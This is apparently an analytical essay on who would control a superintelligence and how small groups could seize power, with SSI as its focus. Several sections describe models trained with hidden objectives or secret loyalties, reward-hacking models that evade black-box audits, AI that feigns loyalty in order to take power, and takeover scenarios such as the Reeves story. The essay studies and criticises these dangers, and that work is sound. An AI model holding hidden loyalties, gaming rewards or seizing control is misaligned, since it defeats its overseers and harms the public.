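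Many of the technical safeguards resemble a bank's precautions against fraud. Different teams handle different stages of development, and several people review the code. After training, the company records a digital fingerprint of the model and stores it in several places, so that people can later check whether anyone has altered the model. These measures have to work against the chief executive too, since he is best placed to demand an exception. A company of 50 people would find it harder to separate duties than a company of 1,000, but a company of any size can easily record a fingerprint.

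Forethought also wants companies to tell trusted outsiders what their internal systems can do, who uses them and with how much computing power. It recommends sharing access to those capabilities too, though how widely depends on how dangerous they are.

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Strategy and persuasion | Usually the public; otherwise staff, auditors and politicians from every major party |
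| Finding security flaws | First the people who protect critical systems, then others |
| AI research | Staff from several teams, and outside auditors |
| Weapons development | Very few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |

Deciding how a system should interpret its rules is one of the hardest parts. If a system follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, the writer has far too much power. A committee could settle unclear cases instead, but if every system obeyed the committee, it could stage a coup. A system that relied on its own reading of the text might act on a loophole nobody had noticed. Forethought doesn't claim to have solved this, and mainly recommends testing the rules against as many strange cases as possible.

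A determined leader could also remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that governments and companies can make some of them contractual, so that neither can drop them alone. It also thinks many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, which safeguards can prevent. This seems true of most people, but it is probably least true of those who work hardest to become leaders.

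In an online discussion of the report, one reader worried that leaders would fight coups by putting their own allies in charge of the laboratories. Fear that the other side will seize power can make people want more power themselves. Another reader replied that only one small group can win by seizing power, so almost everyone does better by cooperating to prevent any coup.

A more unsettling objection was that a human takeover might be less bad than an AI takeover. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. If a human takeover always prevented an AI one, it would reduce the expected loss whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above about 10 per cent. Many people who study AI risk put the chance higher than that. If a human takeover would instead destroy half the future's value, the chance of an AI takeover would have to exceed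 about 50 per cent.

Finnveden doubted that a human coup would reliably prevent an AI takeover. Plotters would have to trust their AI systems with great power, and they couldn't ask many people to help monitor them, because most people would oppose the plot. A system that was only pretending to be loyal would then have an excellent opportunity to take power itself. A coup in one country also wouldn't necessarily end the race with others. The objection is still a useful reminder that a safeguard against human plotters shouldn't make it easier for AI to escape control.

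### Systems that never leave the building

All these routes start with internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collected the little that was public about it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out, the company had a model that was just as capable. Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect such delays to grow. A system that can do a researcher's job may be worth more to its developer in internal use than in sales, and rivals can't learn from a product that isn't on the market.

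An internal system may also have fewer restrictions. Laboratories experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal system might be able to read, change and run the company's code, perhaps including the code used to oversee it or train its successor. Stix and colleagues say that no public evidence shows what permissions companies give these systems.

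They give SSI as an example, inferring from its promise of one product that any earlier systems, including ones people might consider AGI, will very likely stay inside the company. Sutskever's later remarks about gradual release make that less certain. The inference doesn't suggest that anyone at SSI would misuse those systems.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that a rapid internal improvement in AI could let a company accumulate power unnoticed until it disrupted democratic institutions. It recommends limiting who can use each internal system and setting up a company board to oversee decisions about internal use and a company team to monitor that use. The company would also describe each system to selected staff and government agencies before using it. In return, a government might offer energy and better security. SSI could accept such an arrangement without publishing any research.

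The recommendations are addressed to companies, so they depend on the goodwill of the people they would restrain. But Stix and colleagues also reviewed the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, and found that they often restrict internal access and use, so governments have some experience regulating things that are not on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often improve a released AI system when its problems become visible, but internal use produces no such public signals.

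### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) guessed that companies usually had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer because their leaders would fear public anger, faster competition and a government shutdown, and to use it in the meantime to build even stronger systems.

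He thinks this is unsafe because only a few dozen people would check whether the systems could be trusted. An even smaller group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to ignore. If a system hid its faults from its developers, one mistake by this group could be catastrophic, and there would be no outsiders who might notice it.

He considers it unethical because the same small group would have unprecedented power if the systems did work. They could use it to take over the government. Even people who would never plan a coup could easily ask their AI how to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made earlier.

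Kokotajlo predicts that a laboratory's leaders would tell the White House about a secret project early, because a president who has already approved the project is likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor. If he is right, official involvement could make a project less accountable.

He used to hold nearly the opposite view. He thought openness would start a race that a company willing to cut corners or grab power would win, so it seemed better for good people to build superintelligence first. He now thinks that rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government would learn of a secret project even if the American public didn't. The Manhattan Project hid the bomb from most of Congress but not from Soviet spies. He also decided that he hadn't taken concentrated power seriously enough, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse it.

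Kokotajlo doesn't want companies to publish everything. He proposes a compromise in which the public knows what the best systems can do and can criticise the people making decisions about them. Scientists could study the systems, but terrorists couldn't download them. Once a laboratory's models reached agreed test scores, it would do the following:

- publish its best internal results
- let at least 10,000 outside researchers use its internal models under heavy monitoring
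- publish its argument that the work is safe, and invite comments
- let employees criticise that argument in public without asking permission

10,000 researchers would be about 200 times SSI's staff. But they wouldn't be customers, so the company could let them in and still take a straight shot to superintelligence. The proposal also wouldn't require SSI to reveal how it trains its models, which is what Sutskever argued in 2016 should be kept secret. Kokotajlo is more confident about the problem than about these remedies.

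### What openness would give away

Other commenters on Kokotajlo's post thought he underestimated the downsides. Even if the training methods stayed secret, good test results would show rivals which research was working and help them raise money for it. If rivals could use the model, they could also train their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. China may find out through spying no matter what a laboratory does, but American companies probably spy on each other much less.

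Forcing companies to share their secrets might also help the more careless ones, since a company that spends a lot on secrecy may also spend a lot on safety. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this worry some support, because teams in it often took less care when they knew more about each other's abilities.

Misuse seems the easier problem. Commenters suggested limiting how much each researcher could use the model and having people read about one conversation in a thousand. One commenter doubted that misuse would be a serious concern with only 10,000 users, except in biology and perhaps in helping rival laboratories.

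Publishing test scores would do unusual harm to SSI, whose hopes depend on a better method. If a small company published an extraordinary score, everyone would learn that such a method existed, including several rivals with thousands of engineers. A rule for every laboratory would be fairer than asking SSI to go first, and SSI would learn about its rivals' internal systems in return.

### How likely is someone to speak out?

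If a company publishes nothing, the public has to rely on its employees for information. Forethought describes whistleblower protection, which some states already give certain staff, as a failsafe for when other forms of transparency fail. How well it works depends partly on how many people know what is going on.

Suppose *N* insiders know of a plot and each independently has a probability *p* of speaking out. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same formula as in the unilateralist's curse. Here, though, a larger group helps, because someone is more likely to expose the plot. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance is about 40 per cent with 50 insiders and more than 99.9 per cent with 1,000.

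On these numbers, SSI is too small to have a safeguard that a large company would have almost automatically. But the 1 per cent figure is invented. If each of the 50 people had a 4.5 per cent chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one would do so would rise to 90 per cent, and people might well be more willing to report a coup than a missed safety test.

The insiders also probably would not decide independently. The same founders hired them, they own shares in the same company, and they have heard the same explanation of what it is doing. The last column of the table assumes an even chance that the company's culture keeps everyone quiet. Otherwise each person has a 2 per cent chance of speaking, so each person's overall chance is still 1 per cent.

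| People who know | Independent decisions | Shared culture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 40% | 32% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

With a shared culture, adding employees can never raise the chance above 50 per cent. Influence can also work in the other direction. At OpenAI in 2023, each signature on the staff's letter presumably made the next one easier, and one resignation at SSI could likewise make the next one easier.

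The first row may be the most important, because safety depends on how many people know about a system. Kokotajlo expects laboratories to divide their staff into sealed groups, so that few employees see the latest systems. A company of 1,000 that told five people would be no safer than a company of five. SSI's staff might have an advantage here, since it's hard to hide things from colleagues in an office of 50, but nobody outside knows how SSI divides its work.

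Speaking out also might not stop anything, because the whistleblower has to convince people who have never heard of the system while the company, and perhaps the White House, denies it.

If AI systems replaced the staff, there might be nobody left to report a plot. Forethought suggests training the systems to alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. That could work well, but the formula would no longer apply. A billion copies of one model would probably all report the plot or all keep quiet, so they would count more like one employee.

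### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

Outsiders might not need a whistleblower if they could examine a system and tell whom it served. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system that developers use to reward good answers. Then they asked four teams who didn't know about this objective to look for anything worrying.

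Three teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke responses that would reveal the objective, and used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

Four teams are too few to measure how much access helps, and the objective was a strange habit rather than loyalty to a person. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studied secret loyalty directly. Auditors who could only question a model mostly missed the loyalty, even when they knew whom the model served, but checks of the training data could expose it.

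According to both studies, an auditor needs to see more than a customer does. SSI's lack of customers therefore matters less than it first seems, at least for this danger, because millions of people chatting with a model might never notice a narrow loyalty. A company could also defeat an audit just by limiting what the auditor sees, so Forethought asks for access to the training data, the model's internals and ideally the code and its history. A chief executive with something to hide would have a respectable excuse for refusing, since these are also the company's most valuable secrets.

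### Would the AI refuse to help?

A system with no hidden loyalty might still refuse to help its owner seize power, as a soldier can refuse an order. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 current models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, refuse requests about gaining power.

They wrote 192 requests of each of three kinds: those where the user gained power at nobody's expense, those where another party lost power without the user gaining any, and those where the user took power from another party. They added 192 requests that didn't shift power but that models often refuse for other reasons. Each model got each request once, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and another AI model judged whether it had refused.

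On average, the models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 per cent of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6 per cent of requests to take someone else's power. The order was the same for all 24 models. They also refused more often when more people stood to lose power. They refused 13.8 per cent of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3 per cent of requests to take it from a society.

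The models helped, at least partly, with nearly three-fifths of the requests to take power from a society. These requests mentioned no illegal or harmful methods, and people often take power from each other legitimately. An opposition party that asks for help winning an election, for example, wants to take power from the government, so a model that always refused such requests would be a poor assistant in a democracy.

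The odds of refusal roughly doubled for every kind of request that shifted power when the user claimed to be an AI agent, though the difference was smaller when the target was a society. A leader who gave his orders through an AI workforce might therefore meet more resistance than one who typed them himself, but the AI agents could pretend to be people.

Martorell and colleagues also found that models' average refusal rates for power-shifting requests ranged from 1.0 to 35.1 per cent, so anyone who could choose a model could choose a compliant one. In a preliminary test on eight models, enabling reasoning reduced refusals. The study measured only first answers, and a persistent user might overcome some refusals.

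PowerBench doesn't test requests for help with a coup. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) comes closer, testing ten models on 96 requests about military coups, election manipulation, press censorship and other tools of authoritarian rule. Even a perfect record on such a test would apply only to the version of a model that the researchers could use. Insiders may have a version that never refuses, and if a company has released nothing, outsiders have no version to test.

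### Games and scenarios

No experiment can show how people would behave with a superintelligence, so some researchers have turned to role-play and fiction. In the game Intelligence Rising, players run governments and technology companies while AI advances. Over four years and 43 games, facilitators noticed that races made the imagined world less stable, that cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and that players reached international agreements which then came under strain (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024).

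These games are organised exercises in imagination. The designers decide what the technology can do, the players know that nobody will really die, and the facilitators report what struck them. If a company seized power in ten of the 43 games, that wouldn't mean the real chance was 23 per cent. Games are more useful for finding moves that planners hadn't thought of and for giving officials some practice before they have to make such decisions quickly.

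AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, imagines a small oversight committee of company leaders and government officials. Its members learn that the company's best system may be deceiving them and must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending they do, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other they slow down and build a safer system, which leaves the committee in control of a superintelligence. Kokotajlo cites this happier ending as an example of how a small group could be tempted by its own power.

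Forethought tells a story about a government project led by a scientist called Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Then he starts to fear, as many people would, that the Pentagon will turn his work into a weapon, so he makes every future system secretly loyal to himself. The American military soon deploys drones, tanks and communication networks with this hidden loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, robots surround the White House on Reeves's orders and he declares himself head of state.

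A commenter on Kokotajlo's post imagined a similar but hopeful scenario about SSI. If "Ilya's lab" were ahead, the commenter wrote, Sutskever might make last-minute changes so that the system worked for humanity first, whatever the White House had ordered, and it might be too late to undo them by the time anyone noticed. The commenter offered no evidence that Sutskever would do this. Another commenter argued that trusting developers to make a system loyal to humanity is much the same as letting them make it loyal to themselves and hoping they are nice, because either way they have all the power.

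## Who should decide how a superintelligence is used? Proposals and opinion surveys

Both commenters assumed that whoever finishes a superintelligence also decides what it does. Other people have proposed giving that decision to shareholders, a national government, a group of governments, panels of citizens or the AI itself. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, ranks such answers from the narrowest to the widest. He compared essays by AI leaders in September and found that 12 of the 14 assumed a handful of people would decide.

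### The founders

If nobody arranges anything else in time, the founders decide by default. Forethought notes that a project with a decisive lead could give power back, for example by handing the model's weights to political leaders, but it would do so only if it wanted to. At SSI, Sutskever would presumably decide, subject to any approval the company's private documents require.

The main case for letting founders decide is that they understand the system and can act quickly. Nick Bostrom, who otherwise favours wide ownership, compares the arrival of superintelligence to a military campaign, which nobody can run by issuing regulations. He argues that the faster things move, the more depends on the competence and values of the people in key positions. But a field commander also answers to a government. The need for speed is a good reason to let engineers shut down a misbehaving model immediately,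 but a much weaker reason to let them choose what the system is for, since people can discuss that years in advance.

Sutskever once wanted a much wider group to decide. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he, Altman and Brockman argued that people around the world should democratically decide on the "bounds and defaults" for AI systems, with individual users having a lot of control within those limits. They admitted that they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. SSI's founding statement, published a year later, includes nothing on the subject.

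Sutskever may still hold that view. But a founder who intends to let others decide has to put a decision-maker in place before the system is finished, and SSI has announced no work on this.

### Shareholders

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies build AGI and that people all over the world buy shares in them. In his most detailed example, a single "AGI Corp" trades publicly in the United States. Foreign governments also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country, and charities buy some on behalf of humanity. Managers choose the products and answer to a board. The American government can block a dangerous product or halt development, but it promises not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively.

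The model is attractive because most of it already exists. Courts and investors have long experience with property rights, whereas a new institution built for AGI would first be tested when failure would do the most harm. Foreign rivals who owned part of the company would also have less reason to race or sabotage it. In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom called the model "basically the status quo" and said he did not have very strong conviction in it.

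He defends its fairness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share something equally and everyone else has none of it, then

Gini = 1 − *p*

Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a project that belonged equally to all of them would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that ownership of the world's shares scores between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly less unequal. A project that belonged equally to SSI's 50 or so employees would score almost exactly 1.

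The coefficient measures how evenly ownership is spread, but not who would win a vote. By Bostrom's figures, the richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the country's publicly traded shares. In a company with the same pattern of ownership and one vote per share, the richest 1 per cent could outvote everyone else. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more.

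Bostrom's share classes could concentrate power further. He imagines Class A shares with one vote each, Class B with 10 and Class C with 1,000, and suggests that founders might get some Class C shares. If founders held 1 per cent of the shares as Class C and everyone else held Class A, the founders would cast 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread, but a company could adopt his share classes and still leave most of the votes with a few people.

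Bostrom thinks large institutional investors from countries friendly to the United States could probably negotiate a stake in SSI. Anyone with a brokerage account can already own a tiny part of SSI, without a vote in it, by buying NVIDIA or Alphabet shares. A public share sale would bring SSI closer to Bostrom's model, but it would also expose the company to the short-term commercial pressure its founders set out to avoid.

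Bostrom's model has a more basic mismatch with a straight shot to superintelligence. He intends it for the period between now and full superintelligence, after which he thinks governance may need fundamental changes, but a straight-shot project sells nothing during that period.

### A national government

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that the American government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that no start-up could handle superintelligence. The AI laboratories might join as contractors, much as Lockheed Martin builds aircraft for the Pentagon. The president would decide how to use the system, through a chain of command, with Congress and the courts as checks.

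His best argument is that the American constitution has restrained powerful people for more than two centuries, whereas OpenAI's board couldn't keep its chief executive out for a week after firing him. A government can also protect a laboratory from foreign spies much better than the laboratory can protect itself.

But a national project would exclude people in every other country. Bostrom points out that 95.8 per cent of people live outside the United States, and that even Americans might lose their say if the project didn't stay under democratic control. A president with an obedient superintelligence might be able to stay in power without being re-elected.

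*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests precautions including specialised auditors in addition to the usual government oversight, a team that monitors risks separately from the people managing them, and a prepared response to "internal power grabs". These are sensible, although a leader planning a power grab would probably want to appoint the auditors.

In 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and later joined OpenAI, described the dispute in Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Anthropic had signed a contract in 2024 that let the Department of Defense use Claude for classified work but restricted mass surveillance inside the United States and weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. The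 department, by then called the Department of War, tried to renegotiate. Anthropic gave way on some points but largely kept those two restrictions.

The department then cancelled the contract and designated Claude a supply-chain risk, which kept at least some defence contractors from using it. The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, noted that the government usually reserves this label for companies like Huawei.

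The government and Anthropic each had a reasonable claim. Voters elect a government, not Anthropic, to decide about defence. But citizens might also be glad that somebody refused to help the government watch them. No rule settled who was right, so the result depended on what each side could do to the other.

The government has also forced a model, Anthropic's Fable, offline for a few weeks. In *AI #175*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that this set a precedent for ordering models offline at 90 minutes' notice, in his view because of a misunderstanding. Officials can evidently act fast against a model they know about, but they would not know about SSI's if the company used it only internally.

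### A group of governments

When CBS asked Dario Amodei in September whether he would hand the technology over to the government, he said he worried that one government could abuse it as easily as one company could. He preferred some kind of joint governance by democratically elected governments, and thought it would take years to arrange.

Forethought has the most detailed plan for who should decide how a superintelligence is used. It is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that several governments founded in the 1960s to build and own the first global network of communications satellites. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar chose Intelsat over the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because they expect people to use AGI mainly for commerce.

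Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a detailed plan with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and then superintelligence. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. They would vote in proportion to their equity, which the plan divides as follows.

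| Holder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing", meaning those that have stopped training frontier models | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

The United States could settle everyday questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought reasons that other countries can get most of the benefit by influencing a few important decisions, and that the project would be less likely to become bureaucratic if the United States ran it day to day.

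If all the equity carries votes, the United States and the other eight founders together have 67 per cent, just over two-thirds. But companies and individuals who buy shares get no votes. If they buy the whole 23 per cent and the project counts only voting shares, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and can take major decisions alone.

One version of the plan prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree, so any four of the nine could block a major decision. The draft treaty at the end of the same document omits that condition, and small drafting choices like this would determine whether the international body was really international.

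The plan backs up voting with technical safeguards. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, if engineers can make that work, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. These safeguards matter most if the United States tries to seize the system after the project has built it.

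Forethought's note calls the choice of founders unjust to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. It also concedes that private development under good regulation might concentrate power less. The note is unfinished and its author didn't plan to continue it, so it is better evidence of how hard such an arrangement is to design than of what governments would agree to.

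Under the draft treaty, SSI could train models using up to 10^27 operations without asking for permission. A company with 50,000 chips, running as in the earlier example, would take about 290 days to reach that limit. Training beyond the limit would require approval and inspectors, or a contract to work for the project.

### Citizens' assemblies and other public input

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen more or less at random, who hear evidence and make recommendations. Ireland set up an assembly of 99 members and a chair to consider its ban on abortion. The assembly recommended ending the ban, and about 66 per cent of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

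The members of such an assembly don't have shares to protect or elections to win, and they get time to learn about the subject. The assembly can also be much more representative than any of the bodies above. A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would include only about 42 Americans.

AI companies have tried something similar on a small scale. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles that guide Claude. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* dismisses this as little more than "market research", because the company decides whether and how to use the answers. It adds that companies ask people how they would adjust the technology, but never whether to build it.

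Amodei's remarks partly support the criticism. He told Dwarkesh Patel in February that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's principles, but that he wouldn't do it now because legislatures are so slow. He has a point about speed, but a company could convene an assembly today to discuss decisions that may be years away, which would remove much of the hurry.

The harder problem is enforcement. Ireland's assembly had no power of its own, and its recommendation mattered because voters and then parliament acted on it. A world assembly would have no voters or parliament to act on its recommendations. If it told SSI not to use a finished system in some way, SSI could ignore it.

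### The AI itself

The last candidate is the AI system itself. A *handover* means deliberately giving an AI system control over society's main decisions. People in San Francisco had discussed the idea for years, and in November 2026 it reached a much wider audience.

In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) described a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large laboratories and expected an AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative after superintelligence and thought it much better than everybody dying. After three weeks in the city, Teslo, a scientist and writer, had already found this way of thinking common.

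The blogger Scott Alexander made the fullest case for handover to AI in *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh, one version is a "President Claude", an aligned AI that wins an election. Another is the "Parliament of Angels", in which each person has an AI representative that votes as that person would after thousands of hours of study. Teslo thinks Alexander favours the most extreme version, called "God". If people built a godlike AI and could "determine to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, he would let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity.

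The argument is stronger than it first sounds. If a system really were wiser and kinder than any human ruler, making it obey a human ruler would make the world worse. The Parliament of Angels would also let ordinary people vote on matters they never have time to study. (It would need eight billion trustworthy representatives, though, and if one company trained them all, a single secret loyalty could swing every vote.)

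Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in, and how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Both questions apply to the word "our" in Alexander's condition. Somebody has to examine the system, declare it aligned and type the instruction. In a secret laboratory, a few dozen people would do this for everyone. The same would be true if they built in Sutskever's suggested concern for all sentient life. A handover still leaves the question of which humans decide, and it makes one of their decisions final.

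Even some people who want to slow AI down envision a handover. In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five others published *AI 2040*, a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Teslo considers it the most concrete account of a handover yet written.

Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, worries about a handover of control to AI that nobody chooses. He set out the idea in *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. OpenAI published it with a note that the views are his own. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest money better than people can, even people assisted by AI. Human managers would only slow the company down, so its owners let the AI systems run it, and competitors have to do the same. If this happens everywhere,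 humans lose control of the economy without anyone having voted for it.

This scenario could happen without a single project or secrecy, so having many competing companies wouldn't prevent it. It may be the best reason not to treat competition as a complete solution to concentrated power.

Ball's remedies attracted criticism too. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a report on the lecture in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, interprets Ball as wanting to restrict AI knowledge to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. Those measures would keep humans in charge, but only a very small number of them. Parekh similarly says that, for at least the next decade, control is more likely to pass to a handful of laboratories and the governments that regulate them.

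In late November, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that rival executives were objecting to a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. It also quoted an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted to surrender human free will absurd, and said he had always argued that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. One old slide is weak evidence of what a company now intends. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley has asked founders and regulators to disclose where they stand on handover. Such disclosures would be better evidence, and SSI's founders could state their position in a sentence.

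### OpenAI's answer and what it leaves open

OpenAI responded on 30 November with a statement in which Altman and Brockman wrote that people must remain in control of the future. They disagree with Alexander mainly about what alignment can achieve. He would trust a fully aligned AI with everything, while they argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The limits they propose would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

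OpenAI's earlier *Introducing AI Futures* makes a similar argument, calling for a balance of power in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest. The new statement says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it doesn't describe how society would do that.

Constantin noticed three more practical omissions: where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, and what would happen to one that didn't.

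The first limit is difficult partly because OpenAI prefers to measure progress by perplexity, and people are bad at predicting text. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small models did better than the human participants. AI passed people by that measure years ago, so perplexity can track progress from one model to the next but can't show how far a model exceeds human intelligence. OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations and would have to rely mostly on those.

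In a 2023 OpenAI post, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful projects and require audits. OpenAI's new statement is less specific, proposing common standards without naming an inspector.

The lack of a penalty may be the most serious gap. A fine would deter a company that expected to keep competing in an ordinary market, but not one that expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking the limit, because with that advantage it would no longer have to pay. Any penalty has to take effect before the company gains the advantage, for instance by cutting off its supply of chips.

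Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied on 4 December in *Being Against Handoverism*. He also opposes a handover and had called OpenAI's post excellent, but he argued that saying "handoff is not the plan" is not itself a plan. Every alternative he had seen either involved something worse or was too unstable to last. Companies, he wrote, talk vaguely about doing something democratic and hope that they and their wiser AIs will work it out later. The only plan he considers no worse than a handover is to not build superintelligence.

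Ball's story about the company that gives up human control shows why Mowshowitz expects instability. If keeping humans in charge is any disadvantage, those who don't will win unless somebody stops them. His own plan, not building superintelligence, has the same problem, because somebody would have to stop anyone who tried. A ban might be easier to enforce than a requirement to keep humans in charge, since a few enormous data centres are more visible than the way millions of people use AI, though a small laboratory with an efficient method would be harder to spot.

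His challenge is hardest on SSI. OpenAI at least has a proposal with holes in it.

### A cure and a weapon

Suppose a finished system could give its owner both a cure for malaria and a way to disable every rival AI project without killing anyone. The table shows who could authorise each and who could stop it under each arrangement, assuming people follow the rules.

| Who decides | Who could authorise the cure | Who could authorise disabling rivals | Who could stop them |
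|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | The chief executive | The chief executive | The board, if it has the power; staff who refuse or speak out; a government that finds out in time |
| Shareholders | The managers | The managers and the board | The host government; shareholders, by replacing directors |
| A national government | The agency in charge | Probably the president | Congress and the courts, if they know |
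| The Intelsat-style project | The United States alone, once members have agreed to deploy the system | Two-thirds of votes, plus two-thirds of founders in one version | The United States; four other founders in that version; any founder with access to a kill switch |
| A citizens' assembly | Whoever convened it, after its advice | Whoever convened it, after its advice | The assembly, only if a law makes its decision binding |
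| The AI | The AI | The AI | Nobody, unless people have kept a working off switch |

In every row, the cure would face more obstacles than the table shows. Somebody has to manufacture it, test it on patients and persuade each country's medicines regulator to approve it, whereas disabling rivals might take one command. Existing institutions are therefore much better at stopping the cure, which most people would welcome, than at stopping the disabling of rivals.

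Delay also does much more harm in some decisions than in others. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so around 50,000 people would die during each month spent debating an effective cure. A month spent debating whether to attack other countries' laboratories, however, might prevent a war. A body far too slow to decide on the cure could be about right for deciding on the attack, and different people could make the two decisions. Forethought's plan separates everyday decisions from major ones, and an attack on rivals would almost certainly count as major, since the draft treaty lists deployment and enforcement as major decisions.

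That treaty would give rivals little protection, however. Its promise not to violate sovereignty covers only countries in good standing, and a country loses that standing if it has a rival frontier project.

Shareholders might be better than they sound at stopping a company from sabotaging its competitors. Owners would normally profit from the destruction of their company's competitors, but large index funds own shares in nearly every listed technology company, so sabotage would wipe out part of their own investments. As shareholders in AGI Corp, they would have a selfish reason to vote against it. SSI's private investors may have less reason to object, although one of them, Alphabet, would certainly do so if consulted, because it owns Google DeepMind.

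The founders' row has the fewest formal checks, and the first of those checks may not exist at SSI. If it doesn't, Sutskever could defend the attack as a rescue, and nobody else would be there to judge whether it was a rescue.

### What surveys have found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should either wait until it was proven safe and controllable or never be developed. It also reported that 73 per cent supported robust regulation and 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

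In a random sample of that size, the first result would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The wording matters more, because the 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superintelligence once it was proven safe and people who would never accept it. The phrase "proven safe" is also hard to oppose and doesn't specify who would judge the proof. Obsolete's claim that people would vote against AGI if given the chance goes further than this result supports, since many of the 64 per cent may only want someone to check first that superintelligence is safe.

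The Pew Research Center has asked whom people trust with AI, which is closer to the question of control. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports its August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults. In that survey, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Americans who don't want SSI to make the decision may not want the government to make it either.

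Pew then asked more than 28,000 people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate the use of AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports the following medians across those countries.

| Regulator | Trust it to regulate AI effectively |
|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% |
| The European Union | 53% |
| The United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

This is awkward for both government plans, because in the typical country surveyed, only a minority of people trust the country most likely to run a national project and to hold 52 per cent of an international one. People trust the European Union much more, but it has no laboratory close to building a superintelligence.

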